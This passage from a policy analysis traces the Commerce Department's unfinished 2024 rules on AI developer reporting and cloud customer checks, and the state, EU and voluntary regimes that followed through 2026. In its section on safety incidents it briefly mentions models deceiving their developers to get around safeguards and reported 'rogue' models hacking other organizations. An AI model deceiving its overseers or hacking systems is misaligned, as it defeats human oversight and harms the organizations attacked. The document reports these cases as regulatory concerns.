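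The Center for Data Innovation also feared that the rule would burden open-source projects, where it can be hard to say who owns a model. The fear seems exaggerated for training runs of this size, because some organization has to pay for the tens of thousands of chips, and that organization can answer the questions. The question about who possesses the weights makes little sense for a model that anyone can download, but a developer could reply that it had published them.

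### Why BIS described AI as a defense industry

Because BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, it had to connect the reports to the national defense. The proposal's preamble begins with existing uses of AI, such as models in military aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software. Its evidence is defense and technology companies' own publicity, including Shield AI's announcement that it had used AI to fly a jet-powered drone. BIS did not present any of these systems as a dual-use foundation model. It argued that dual-use foundation models could make the same products much better, and that American military suppliers would need them to keep up with foreign rivals.

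BIS gave four reasons for proposing regular reports. The government needed to know how many companies could build such models, to decide whether to encourage more development. It needed to know whether the models were reliable, because an unpredictable model in a weapon could kill people. It needed to know whether companies protected their models against attackers who might disable or manipulate them. It also needed to prepare military suppliers for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

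The arguments about supply and reliability fit the Act well, because a government that buys equipment containing someone else's AI model has an interest in whether the model works and who can tamper with it. The argument about enemies is further from the Act's usual concerns because it treats the model as a threat rather than a supply. BIS connected this argument to industry by saying that the test results would show whether the country needed to invest in defenses.

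Like the January survey, the draft gave BIS no power over the models themselves. Companies did not have to test a model or get permission before training or releasing it, and BIS did not propose to evaluate models itself. In its press release, BIS (2024) called the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", although the draft set no such standards. The Center for AI Policy supported the proposal but warned that reporting requirements did not guarantee responsible behavior.

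### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Republicans in Congress had attacked the use of the Act since the order came out. At a House hearing in December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, said it was inconsistent for Biden to use emergency powers on AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Her objection was about priorities and has no bearing on whether the reporting was lawful.

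The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked BIS to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the Defense Production Act is an emergency law, that AI is not an emergency, and that indefinite reporting would deter innovation and put trade secrets at risk. Its sister organization, Americans for Prosperity, had earlier accused Biden of sidestepping Congress and argued that lawmakers in the 1950s never imagined a President applying the Act to a new technology in peacetime.

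The text of the Act doesn't support the emergency argument. Section 705 lets the President collect information that is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act, with no requirement of a war or an emergency. The draft would only have required companies to answer questions, though the foundation also described it as expanding government oversight. The Act's powers to direct production are in a different part. An analysis in Lawfare drew this distinction in 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was threatening to use the Act against Anthropic. It said that Biden had used the information-gathering part, and that using the compulsion powers instead would be an enormous escalation.

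The intent of the lawmakers of 1950 also matters less because Congress has kept amending the Act. Nicastro (2024) told a House committee in March 2024 that Congress had broadened the definition of national defense, and with it the purposes for which Presidents may use the Act. According to Bullock, the definition now includes homeland security, energy production, space and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Presidents of both parties have used the Act outside military production, for instance to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001.

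BIS quoted the definition of national defense in its preamble but stopped before the words about protecting critical infrastructure. Those words would have helped its case most, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws is an obvious danger to power grids and water systems. The Center for AI Policy asked BIS to add critical infrastructure to its reasoning, which would have strengthened the weak argument about hostile users.

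Other doubts about section 705 are harder to dismiss. Bullock conceded that the government had used it mainly for one-off studies that ended in a report, and BIS carried out such a study of the AI industry in 1994. The September proposal, by contrast, had no end date or planned report, and BIS could change its questions at will. President George H. W. Bush said when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992 that using section 705 to gather industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business. James Baker, a former federal judge, predicted in 2021 that using it on AI companies would meet "challenge and controversy", though he also thought the authority strong and clearly written.

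Bush's remark carries less weight than it seems to, because in 2003 Congress expressly added industry studies to section 705. The critics' better argument is that a "study" normally ends. BIS could reply that the Act doesn't say how long a study may last, and that a yearly snapshot of an industry that changes every few months would be useless to the military. It could also point out that the rest of section 705 authorizes the government to require reports without limiting them to studies. A court would probably have accepted these arguments for questions about training plans, clusters and security. It might have examined the open-ended fourth topic more closely if BIS had used it to ask about something like a chatbot's political bias.

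The Center for AI Policy urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly, and Bullock also thought a new law would be ideal. Such a law would have settled the legal question, and the reporting duty would no longer have depended on an Act that expires unless Congress renews it.

The companies best placed to challenge the rule in court showed little interest in doing so. Bullock found that none of the leading developers who commented had objected to mandatory reporting as such, and many had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. OpenAI came closest to a legal reservation when it asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to verify that safe and reliable AI remained available. That would have ruled out using the reports to build a wider safety regime. Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule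 soon, unless the next administration scrapped it.

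## Why neither rule was final by 20 January 2025

After comments closed, BIS had about nine months to finish the cloud proposal before Trump took office, and a little over three to finish the reporting proposal. The table shows the number of days from Biden's order to each step, and from each step to Trump's inauguration.

| Step | Date | Days since Biden's order | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS sends the survey | 26 January 2024 | 88 | 360 |
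| BIS publishes the cloud proposal | 29 January 2024 | 91 | 357 |
| Comments on the cloud proposal close | 29 April 2024 | 182 | 266 |
| BIS publishes the reporting proposal | 11 September 2024 | 317 | 131 |
| Comments on the reporting proposal close | 11 October 2024 | 347 | 101 |
| Trump revokes the order | 20 January 2025 | 448 | 0 |

No official explanation of either delay has surfaced. The explanations here are inferred from the proposals' dates, the stage each had reached on the government's published agendas, and the other rules that BIS finished in the same months. The reporting proposal's late start is nearly enough to explain why it was not finished. The cloud proposal's delay is harder to explain because BIS had time to finish it. The most likely reason is that its AI provisions needed rewriting while the responsible office had more urgent work.

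### What the revocation removed

On his first day back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked Biden's AI order and dozens of others. The revocation removed some of the legal support for BIS's draft rules but did not withdraw them. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the cloud rule as proposed and not enacted in a text collected in March 2025.

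| Part of the drafts | Source of the authority | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers, with exemptions | IEEPA, through Trump's order of 2021 | Intact |
| Special measures against countries or persons | IEEPA, through Trump's order of 2021 | Intact |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers | IEEPA, through Biden's order | Mostly gone |
| Reports on foreign customers' AI training | IEEPA, through Biden's order | Gone |
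| Quarterly reports by developers and cluster owners | Defense Production Act, through an order of 2012 | Power intact, instruction gone |

IEEPA gives its powers to the President, and Commerce can use only those a President delegates to it. In the preamble to the cloud proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) traced each part to one of the two orders, so it is fairly clear which parts lost their legal basis. The reseller checks are less clear. Trump's order called for rules on verifying any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee" of American cloud services, and someone who rents from a reseller is arguably a sub-lessee, so BIS might have kept some version of those checks.

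The draft reporting rule in the Federal Register cites three authorities: the Defense Production Act, the 2012 order that delegated the Act's powers to Commerce, and Biden's order. The first two were enough to make reporting mandatory even without Biden's order. To rely on them alone, BIS would have had to rewrite the preamble, which presents the rule as carrying out Biden's instructions, and give its own justification for the 10^26 threshold.

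Legally, the revocation blocked only the training reports and most of the reseller checks. A separate instruction issued the same day delayed everything else. It barred agencies from proposing or issuing any rule until an official chosen by the new President had reviewed it, according to Broadridge's *Regulatory Insights* (2025), a newsletter for financial firms. The reporting rule could be finished only if Trump's appointees chose to finish it, and no order required them to do so any longer.

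### Whether this was slow

Neither proposal was late by the usual standards of federal rulemaking when the administration changed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, studied 16 rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Biden's order was less than 15 months old when Trump revoked it.

The delay on the cloud proposal looks worse when counted from Trump's order of 19 January 2021. By 20 January 2025, BIS and the Commerce Department had spent four years and a day on the identity checks.

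OIRA's review typically takes 60 to 90 days, according to *Spring 2024 Regulatory Agenda Highlights* from EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. With the usual 30-day wait after publication, BIS had to publish by 21 December 2024 to have a rule in force on 20 January. That was 71 days after comments closed on the reporting proposal. Even if OIRA had taken only 60 of those days, BIS would have had 11 to read the comments, settle its position and write the final text.

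By the same calculation, the cloud proposal had 236 days between the close of comments and 21 December. A 90-day review would have left BIS 146 days, almost five months, for its own work. BIS could have completed the rule in that time, though cloud providers would not have had to comply by January because the draft gave them up to a year.

### Two rules that BIS did finish

BIS proposed a rule on connected vehicles on 26 September 2024 (Justia, *Department of Commerce September 26, 2024*, 2024), 15 days after the reporting proposal. The rule bans the import or sale of certain Chinese and Russian hardware and software for cars that connect to the internet or drive themselves. Comments closed on 28 October (regulatory newsletter, *DHS proposes to restrict foreign acquisition of protective equipment makers*), and BIS published the final rule 80 days later, on 16 January 2025.

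BIS showed with the vehicle rule that it could take a complicated technology rule from proposal to final text in 112 days. The vehicle rule requires some companies to file yearly declarations that they comply, and it lets others apply for permission to make a banned transaction.

BIS had a head start on the vehicle rule because it issued an advance notice in March 2024 and had months of public responses before it drafted the rule. It issued no such notice for the reporting proposal. A survey gave BIS information from developers, but the public had no chance to object until September.

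If BIS had finished the reporting rule as quickly as the vehicle rule, 80 days after comments closed, it would have published the rule on 30 December 2024. With the usual 30-day wait, the rule would have taken effect on 29 January, nine days after Trump took office, so the new administration's freeze would have applied to it. The law firm Gibson Dunn described the vehicle rule as in procedural limbo after the freeze because it was not due to take effect until 17 March. The vehicle rule did take effect, but it restricted Chinese and Russian products, which Trump's officials had little reason to protect. They had much less reason to keep a reporting duty that came from Biden's AI order.

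At the same speed, BIS would have finished the cloud rule on 18 July 2024.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which tightened export controls on advanced chips and the weights of some AI models, is a weaker comparison. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it on 15 January 2025 as an interim final rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, and invited comments only afterwards. It could do so because export controls are largely exempt from the ordinary requirement of prior comment. The AI reporting rule had no such exemption, and BIS could hardly have claimed the urgency that the Defense Production Act requires for a temporary rule when it had already carried out a survey.

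### The late start, and the survey

BIS sent the survey 88 days after Biden's order and proposed the standing rule 229 days later. The regulatory agenda, a list of planned rules that the government publishes twice a year, first included the AI reporting rule in July 2024. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech, US Persons Controls* (2024) marked it as a new entry under "Prerule Stage", while the cloud proposal was already under "Final Rule Stage".

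BIS then published the reporting proposal on schedule. Fenwick's *Access Control and Emerging Tech Remain Top Priorities in BIS Regulatory Agenda* (2024) reported that BIS expected to publish it in late summer or early fall, and it appeared on 11 September. The causes of the delay therefore mostly came before July.

The survey is the most obvious explanation for the delay in the reporting rule. It met the order's 90-day deadline for reports from developers, and no deadline applied to a standing rule. BIS wrote in September that it had "collected information responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)" through the survey, which suggests that officials regarded the order as at least partly satisfied.

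This is still an inference. BIS may instead have spent the spring studying the answers before drafting the rule, in which case the delay came from using the survey, not from complacency. But the draft follows Biden's order so closely that it shows few signs of such study. The survey also cannot explain why the cloud rule was unfinished, because BIS did not use it to ask cloud companies to identify their foreign customers.

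### Comments and legal doubts

Answering nearly 500 comments on the cloud proposal was a lot of work. Among the most important objections was one based on the Stored Communications Act. It challenged the core of the AI training reporting requirement, so BIS could not have resolved it by adjusting a deadline or a definition.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the draft, it believed its rules were compatible with European and Californian data protection law, either because those laws did not protect the information or because an exception applied. It had no similar argument for the Stored Communications Act.

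A redesign would probably also have required a second round of comments. Courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that the public could have anticipated it. Having foreign customers report to the government themselves, as BSA suggested, might have failed that test. BIS would then have needed a new proposal, another comment period and two more OIRA reviews.

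The agendas contain no sign that BIS planned to propose a rule again. An agency that intended to do so would normally have moved the rule back a stage, but the cloud proposal was at the final stage in July 2024 and still there in December, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech, AI Chip Rule* (2024). However, an agenda entry is weak evidence of what officials were doing. Crews (2025), in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2025*, a yearly critique of regulation from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, notes that most entries are carryovers that move forward "sometimes slowly". In December, for example, BIS's agenda still included a rule to carry out export-control decisions that a group of governments had made in 2022.

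Legal trouble with the training reports also cannot explain why BIS did not finish the identity checks separately. Several industry groups had asked it to split the proposal. The checks had a firm basis in Trump's 2021 order, so a change of government threatened them less than anything else in either draft. BIS may have decided that the checks were not worth a fight with the whole cloud industry, since skilled hackers could evade them and it could not estimate their benefits. Or it may have run out of staff to do the work.

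Comments are a much weaker explanation for why the reporting rule was unfinished. Most commenters wanted changes that BIS could have drafted in days, such as fewer reports a year or a secure way to submit them. None of the leading developers who commented opposed mandatory reporting itself. Doubts about using the Defense Production Act came mostly from groups that opposed the rule, and BIS already knew when it published the proposal that Republicans in Congress objected to using the Act in this way.

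### Staff, and what BIS put first

The two proposals came from different parts of BIS. The office that handles technology supply chains would have enforced the cloud rule, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. That office's program carried out five executive orders, and the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Information and Communications Technology and Services ICTS at Commerce Moved to BIS* lists both Trump's order on cloud customers and Biden's order on AI among them.

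That office also ran the vehicle rule. The July agenda listed two more of its projects, one on drones and one on cloud and data-center services from companies controlled by foreign adversaries. BIS expected to propose the data-center rule in the fall, but the agenda entry was unchanged in December. Of its four large projects, the office finished only the vehicle rule.

Either a staff shortage or a decision to put cars first could explain this record. Public documents support the second explanation more directly. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, which accompanied the fall agenda, lists BIS's four most important upcoming actions, and neither AI proposal is among them. Connected vehicles come first. The others are export controls on machines that make peptides, on support for foreign military and intelligence services, and on foreign security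 forces.

The AI Diffusion Rule is also missing from the list, although BIS published it about a month after the agenda came out. A rule's absence therefore does not prove that BIS had given up on it. The stage headings did not reliably predict which rules would be finished first either. In December, Export Compliance Daily's list had the connected vehicle rule at the proposed stage and both AI proposals at the final stage. Five weeks later, the vehicle rule was final but neither AI proposal was.

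BIS's industry-survey office handled the reporting proposal, but Thea Rozman Kendler, who also oversaw export controls, signed it. Export Compliance Daily listed 37 BIS rules at the final stage in December, up from 26 in July. Many concerned chips, Russia or China. ArentFox Schiff's *Taking Stock* describes BIS's last months under Biden as a run of "hundreds-of-pages-long, industry-changing rules", sometimes more than one in a day. BIS published another chip rule the day after the AI Diffusion Rule.

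This probably left little senior attention for quarterly AI reports, although nobody has shown that a particular chip rule displaced them. Chip controls were also running late. In July, BIS had expected to complete two chip rules from 2023, one by the end of the summer and the other in the fall, but both were still on the December list.

BIS sent the AI Diffusion Rule to other agencies for review in early December, and the trade press reported it within days. There is no known sign that either proposed rule reached that stage.

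### The election and the Congressional Review Act

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI order, so BIS knew when it published the reporting proposal in September that the rule might have little time. Trump won the election on 5 November, 25 days after comments closed. From then on, officials could expect any final rule based on Biden's order to face a hostile administration within weeks.

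The election did not visibly change the plans. The Biden administration released its last regulatory agenda on 13 December, according to CUPA-HR, an association of university personnel staff, and both AI proposals were still on it. But agencies may have written their entries before the vote, and CUPA-HR warned its members that the new administration could change or withdraw any unfinished rule.

Officials also had to consider the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires agencies to send their final rules to Congress. Congress can void a rule by passing a resolution that the President signs, and the Senate can pass the resolution by a simple majority. If a rule arrives too near the end of a session, the next Congress gets a new period to act on it. Tiber Creek Group (2024), a lobbying firm, put the cutoff for the Biden administration at 1 August 2024. The new Congress, in which Republicans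 would control both houses, could vote to void rules finished after that date.

BIS published the reporting proposal after the cutoff had passed. To meet the cutoff with the cloud proposal, BIS would have had to finish the rule within 94 days of the close of comments. That was possible in principle, since the vehicle rule took 80 days, but it was unlikely for a proposal with nearly 500 comments and a serious legal defect.

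Once Congress voids a rule, the agency cannot issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a new law permits it. If BIS had finished the reporting rule in early January and Congress had voided it, a future administration would have needed new legislation to bring back anything similar. For officials who wanted AI reporting, a late final rule was therefore riskier than an unfinished draft, which a future administration could still revive without a new law.

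There is no evidence that anyone at BIS reasoned this way. The Act did not stop officials from finishing other rules late, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2024 Regulatory Year in Review* (2025) lists such "midnight" regulations among the year's notable features. BIS accepted the risk for its rules on connected vehicles and AI chips. Many Republicans supported restrictions on Chinese technology but had attacked the AI reports since 2023, so a vote was more likely to overturn the reporting rule. The Act may have made a rushed final rule less attractive after November, but it cannot explain the ten months before September.

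### Who wanted this result

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation wanted BIS to withdraw the reporting proposal, and the revocation had nearly the same effect by removing the instruction behind it. Critics of the Defense Production Act's use for AI did not need to test their argument in court. In their view, leaving the rule unfinished protected companies' trade secrets and kept the government from gaining standing authority under a defense production law to question software developers.

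Supporters of reporting had the opposite complaint, that BIS's draft asked for too little. The Center for AI Policy had already argued that Congress should write the duty into law, and the revocation strengthened that case. A year after the survey, no developer had a continuing legal duty to tell the federal government about its next model. It is fair to call this a failure even if BIS worked at a normal speed, because the administration had chosen rulemaking, which usually takes years, for a problem it described as urgent.

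The U.S. Chamber of Commerce got only part of what it wanted, because Trump left in force his 2021 order on cloud customers.

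## Reporting by AI developers after the order was revoked, 2025 to 2026

After the order was revoked, BIS could still have questioned AI developers under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but there is no public sign that it has. Developers must now report mainly to California and the European Union, and from 2027 also to New York. The federal government relies on what companies choose to tell it, although in 2026 some had strong reasons to share information.

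### What became of the proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never published a final rule, and no notice withdrawing the draft is known. In February 2026, a tracking site still labeled its copy of BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) a "proposed rule" and paired no final rule with it. The label proves little, because a proposal does not expire when an agency ignores it.

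A withdrawn rule should appear in the government's regulatory agenda, which lists the rules that agencies have completed or dropped since the last edition, according to the Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026). The second Trump administration released its first agenda on 4 September 2025. The agenda included rules that Biden's agencies had been working on in late 2024 but that the new administration no longer seemed to be pursuing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* (2025).

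Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* lists two withdrawn Commerce proposals, both on export controls. The firm's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* lists seven more in the 2026 edition, including planned controls on brain-computer interfaces. The AI reporting rule is not among the withdrawn, pending or long-term rules in either article. But the firm covers only rules that affect international trade, and a reporting duty for American developers may not be one, so BIS may have withdrawn the draft without the firm mentioning it.

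BIS does not seem to have made the reporting rule a priority. The three actions that the Department of Commerce named as BIS's most important for fiscal 2026 concern exports of AI technology, tariffs on copper products and exports of drones. An order of 31 January 2025 also required agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to eliminate for each new one. The government's *Regulatory Reform Report* counts 646 deregulatory actions in fiscal 2025 against five significant new regulations. BIS could have claimed the order's exemption for national security rules, but only if its leaders had wanted the reporting rule.

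The draft is therefore best regarded as abandoned, whether or not BIS formally withdrew it. If it did not, a later administration could in theory go straight to a final rule. That would be risky because the comments date from October 2024 and the preamble relies on a revoked order. A court would probably expect a new round of comment.

BIS has not announced a second AI survey or published anything from the first. Officials may have used the answers internally, and section 705's confidentiality rule would keep those answers from the public. By late 2026 the answers would have been of little use, because the training plans they described were more than two and a half years old.

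### Whether section 705 is still in force

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress missed the 2025 deadline. Most of the government's powers under the Act ended on 30 September, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse* (2025), a note to military contractors from the law firm Haynes Boone. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense says the lapse lasted from October through November 2025, and that the only other lapse in the past 40 years was in 1990 and 1991.

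Congress revived the Defense Production Act in November 2025, but only until 30 January 2026. Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) had lapsed with most of the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists only four sections that never expire, 50 U.S.C. 4514, 4557, 4558 and 4565. In December, the annual defense authorization act extended the Act to 30 September 2026, according to the 2026 update of the same brief.

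That date has also passed, but the Act appears to be in force. Trump invoked it on 22 October 2026 to support oil production and refining, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026). The title of Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) indicates that he relied on section 303, which covers financial support for industry. Like section 705, section 303 is not one of the four permanent sections, so if it was available on 22 October, section 705 almost certainly was too.

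The most likely explanation is a stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September. It extended various expiring programs until 11 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), although the only program that article names is a chemical-safety fee. If the law did extend the Defense Production Act, section 705 would lapse again after 11 December unless Congress renewed it. The House Financial Services Committee approved a bill for a longer renewal 41 to 0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would widen the definition of national defense and let more officials collect information, including on how agencies plan to use the Act.

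If the draft rule had been in force, developers' notifications to BIS would have been due on 15 October 2025, during the lapse, and BIS probably could not have compelled anyone to send them.

### What developers must now report, and to whom

California filled part of the gap first with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must register with the state from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). After first passing the act, New York's legislature rewrote it to follow California's closely. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025,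 and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026.

| | 2024 proposal (never in force) | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk" |
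| Size of company | Any | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Above $500 million in yearly revenue | Any |
| Start date | None | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Planned training runs | Every quarter, six months ahead | No duty | No duty | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold |
| Cluster location and size | Notification from the owner | No duty | No duty | No duty |
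| Protection of weights | Answers to BIS's questions | Published description of security practices | Broadly as in California | Duty to secure the model; documentation for regulators |
| Red-team results | Answers to BIS's questions | Published summary at release; regular summaries to the state on models in internal use | Broadly as in California | Duty to test; documentation for regulators |
| Safety incidents | Not a listed topic | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
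| Maximum penalty | $10,000 and a year in prison | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California and New York took their computing threshold from Biden's order. But California counts the computing used for fine-tuning and other later changes toward the total, a point BIS had left open.

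#### Planned training runs

Neither state requires developers to report what they plan to build. California's publication requirements begin when a company releases a new model, except that large developers must publish a general safety framework and keep it up to date. The closest equivalent to BIS's six-month look-ahead is the European Union's rule that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold or of knowing that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects companies to estimate the total computation before the main training run begins.

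Suppose a large American developer decides in March 2027 to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Training runs from 1 September to 26 December, and the company releases the model in the United States and Europe on 10 February 2028. Under the 2024 proposal, the company would have reported the run to BIS on 15 April 2027. The European Commission should be notified by 15 September at the latest. California may learn nothing specific until the day of release, almost ten months after BIS would have, unless the company starts using the model internally first. If it does, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessment, normally every three months. The federal government has no right to be told of the run, and if the company has no plans to sell in Europe, the Commission isn't told either.

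#### Clusters

The California, New York and European laws have no equivalent of the revoked order's duty to report large computing clusters. They regulate model developers, so they don't cover a company that only owns or rents out chips. Under the European law, developers must document the computing power used to train a model and how long training took, but regulators see this only after training, one model at a time.

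The list of computing clusters is probably the largest loss from the 2024 proposal. It would have shown officials who was able to train a frontier model, including companies that had not yet announced plans to do so. Satellite images and company announcements reveal a good deal about the biggest sites, but not who is using the chips.

#### Protection of model weights

California makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights, and lets them black out details that would expose trade secrets or weaken their security. These public documents will always be vaguer than confidential answers to BIS. But a company that publishes a safety framework must follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue if it does not, whereas BIS could punish a company only for failing to answer or for lying.

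California counts the theft of model weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company apparently would not have to tell the state if an intruder merely copied its best model. European law is stricter, and developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

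#### Red-team results

The states and Europe have arguably gone beyond the proposal on testing. BIS would have collected the results of any tests a company had run, but would not have required any testing. The European Union requires developers of the largest models to test them, including by deliberately attacking them. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks under their own frameworks, publish a summary when they release a model, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

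The states receive a summary written by the company, whereas BIS could have asked for the underlying results and sent follow-up questions within days. An official would have learned more from BIS's questionnaire than from a company's web page about exactly how much a model had helped testers plan a biological attack.

#### Safety incidents

The current laws clearly require more incident reporting than the draft did. BIS's list of topics did not mention incidents, although its open-ended fourth topic would have let the agency ask about them. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents applies to every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, and the state's Office of Emergency Services may pass the reports on to the federal government.

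California's definition of an incident is narrow, however. It covers thefts that hurt someone, harm from a catastrophic risk (roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage), a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) refers to numerous recently disclosed cases of "rogue" models hacking other organizations. A model that broke into another company's servers, hurt nobody and did not mislead its developer would probably fall outside this definition.

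### What Washington hears without a law

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on frontier AI, prompted by the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had announced in April. According to Forkast, a financial news site, the order called for a classified process for measuring models' abilities and a voluntary framework under which developers would disclose information. Forkast described an industry left without a framework after the 1 August deadline. But the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Either way, the public cannot tell what developers are supposed to do under the framework or which of them have accepted it.

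Trump's order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days after he signed it, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, a limit it said the government had requested. OpenAI also wrote, "We previewed our plans and the models' capabilities ahead of today's launch." Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

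The think tank concludes that this is in effect a licensing system, and regards the two regulations that came out of Biden's order as small by comparison. Its evidence for coercion is partly inference, since OpenAI described a request and may have agreed for its own reasons. But the sequence of events does suggest that a developer would now be unwise to surprise Commerce with a powerful new model, so the government may be learning more about some launches than it would have from BIS's questions. It gets this information close to release, from companies that choose to cooperate, and under terms that can change without notice.

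On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord that is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor who reports to the company's board provides some check on the company, but does not give the government a list of planned training runs.

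Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that OpenAI had called for such rules on 9 September. Two years earlier, OpenAI had asked BIS to keep its questions narrow. A single federal rule would suit a company that faces different duties in each state, so OpenAI may not have been asking for more scrutiny.

Trump has also sought a national standard, but to displace state laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The order placed no requirements on developers. If the commission adopted a weak standard and the courts upheld it, developers could face looser requirements than they do now.

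In Congress, the bill closest to restoring the proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to give information to a testing program at the Department of Energy and bar them from deploying models outside that program. The Center for American Progress also names two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the problem.

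### Whether voluntary and state measures are enough

One argument is that voluntary briefings and state and European laws are enough without a federal reporting rule, because few companies are involved, at most 15 by BIS's estimate. Officials can contact that many directly, and the largest have shown that they will brief the government before a launch. State and European laws cover what private briefings do not, by requiring companies to publish safety frameworks and fining those that hide incidents. On this view, a quarterly federal form would mostly repeat what officials already know, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 operations would become outdated, while an informal arrangement could adapt.

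This is a reasonable account of the developers that cooperate, but it provides much less information about a company that has signed nothing, does not sell in Europe and earns less than $500 million a year. Such a company could train a model far above the threshold and have to give California only some basic facts at release and a report if it had a serious accident. The 2024 proposal would have covered both the company and whoever owned the cluster.

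The Center for American Progress instead objects that secret, informal reporting leaves too much to the President. Officials could favor one company over another, and neither the public nor a court would have a record to examine. The group wants Congress to set clear requirements, with disclosure and judicial review. The draft rule would have met part of this concern, because it would have applied the same published requirement to every company above the reporting threshold and given officials no say over releases.

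Existing laws don't settle the question of early warning for either side. The present arrangements may be enough if the government needs to know about a model only when it is about to be released to the public, and if the main developers keep cooperating. If the government needs months to prepare, for example to warn power grid operators about a model that is unusually good at hacking, it needs notice of the training run, which no American law requires. As long as Congress keeps section 705 in force, BIS could ask for that notice with another survey, as it did in January 2024.

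## Cloud customer checks after January 2025, and the export rule of November 2026

As of December 2026, Executive Order 13984, Trump's 2021 order on foreign cloud customers, appears to be in force, and the cloud proposal appears to be unfinished. There is no public sign that a later order has revoked Trump's, or that BIS has completed or formally withdrawn the proposal. Nothing obliges BIS to go further, because the order set no date for a final rule.

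BIS could in principle still finish the identity-check rule, because its legal basis survived the revocation of Biden's order. It would be working from comments more than two and a half years old and would have to leave out the AI training reports. For now, American cloud companies have no general federal duty to verify their foreign customers or to tell the government when one trains a large model.

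The government returned to customer screening through export controls. The 2021 order was a response to hackers renting servers, but officials were now more worried about Chinese companies renting AI chips they could not legally buy. On 19 November 2026, BIS published a rule that requires sellers of advanced chips to identify the customers of foreign data centers that buy the chips.

### How Chinese companies came to rent the chips

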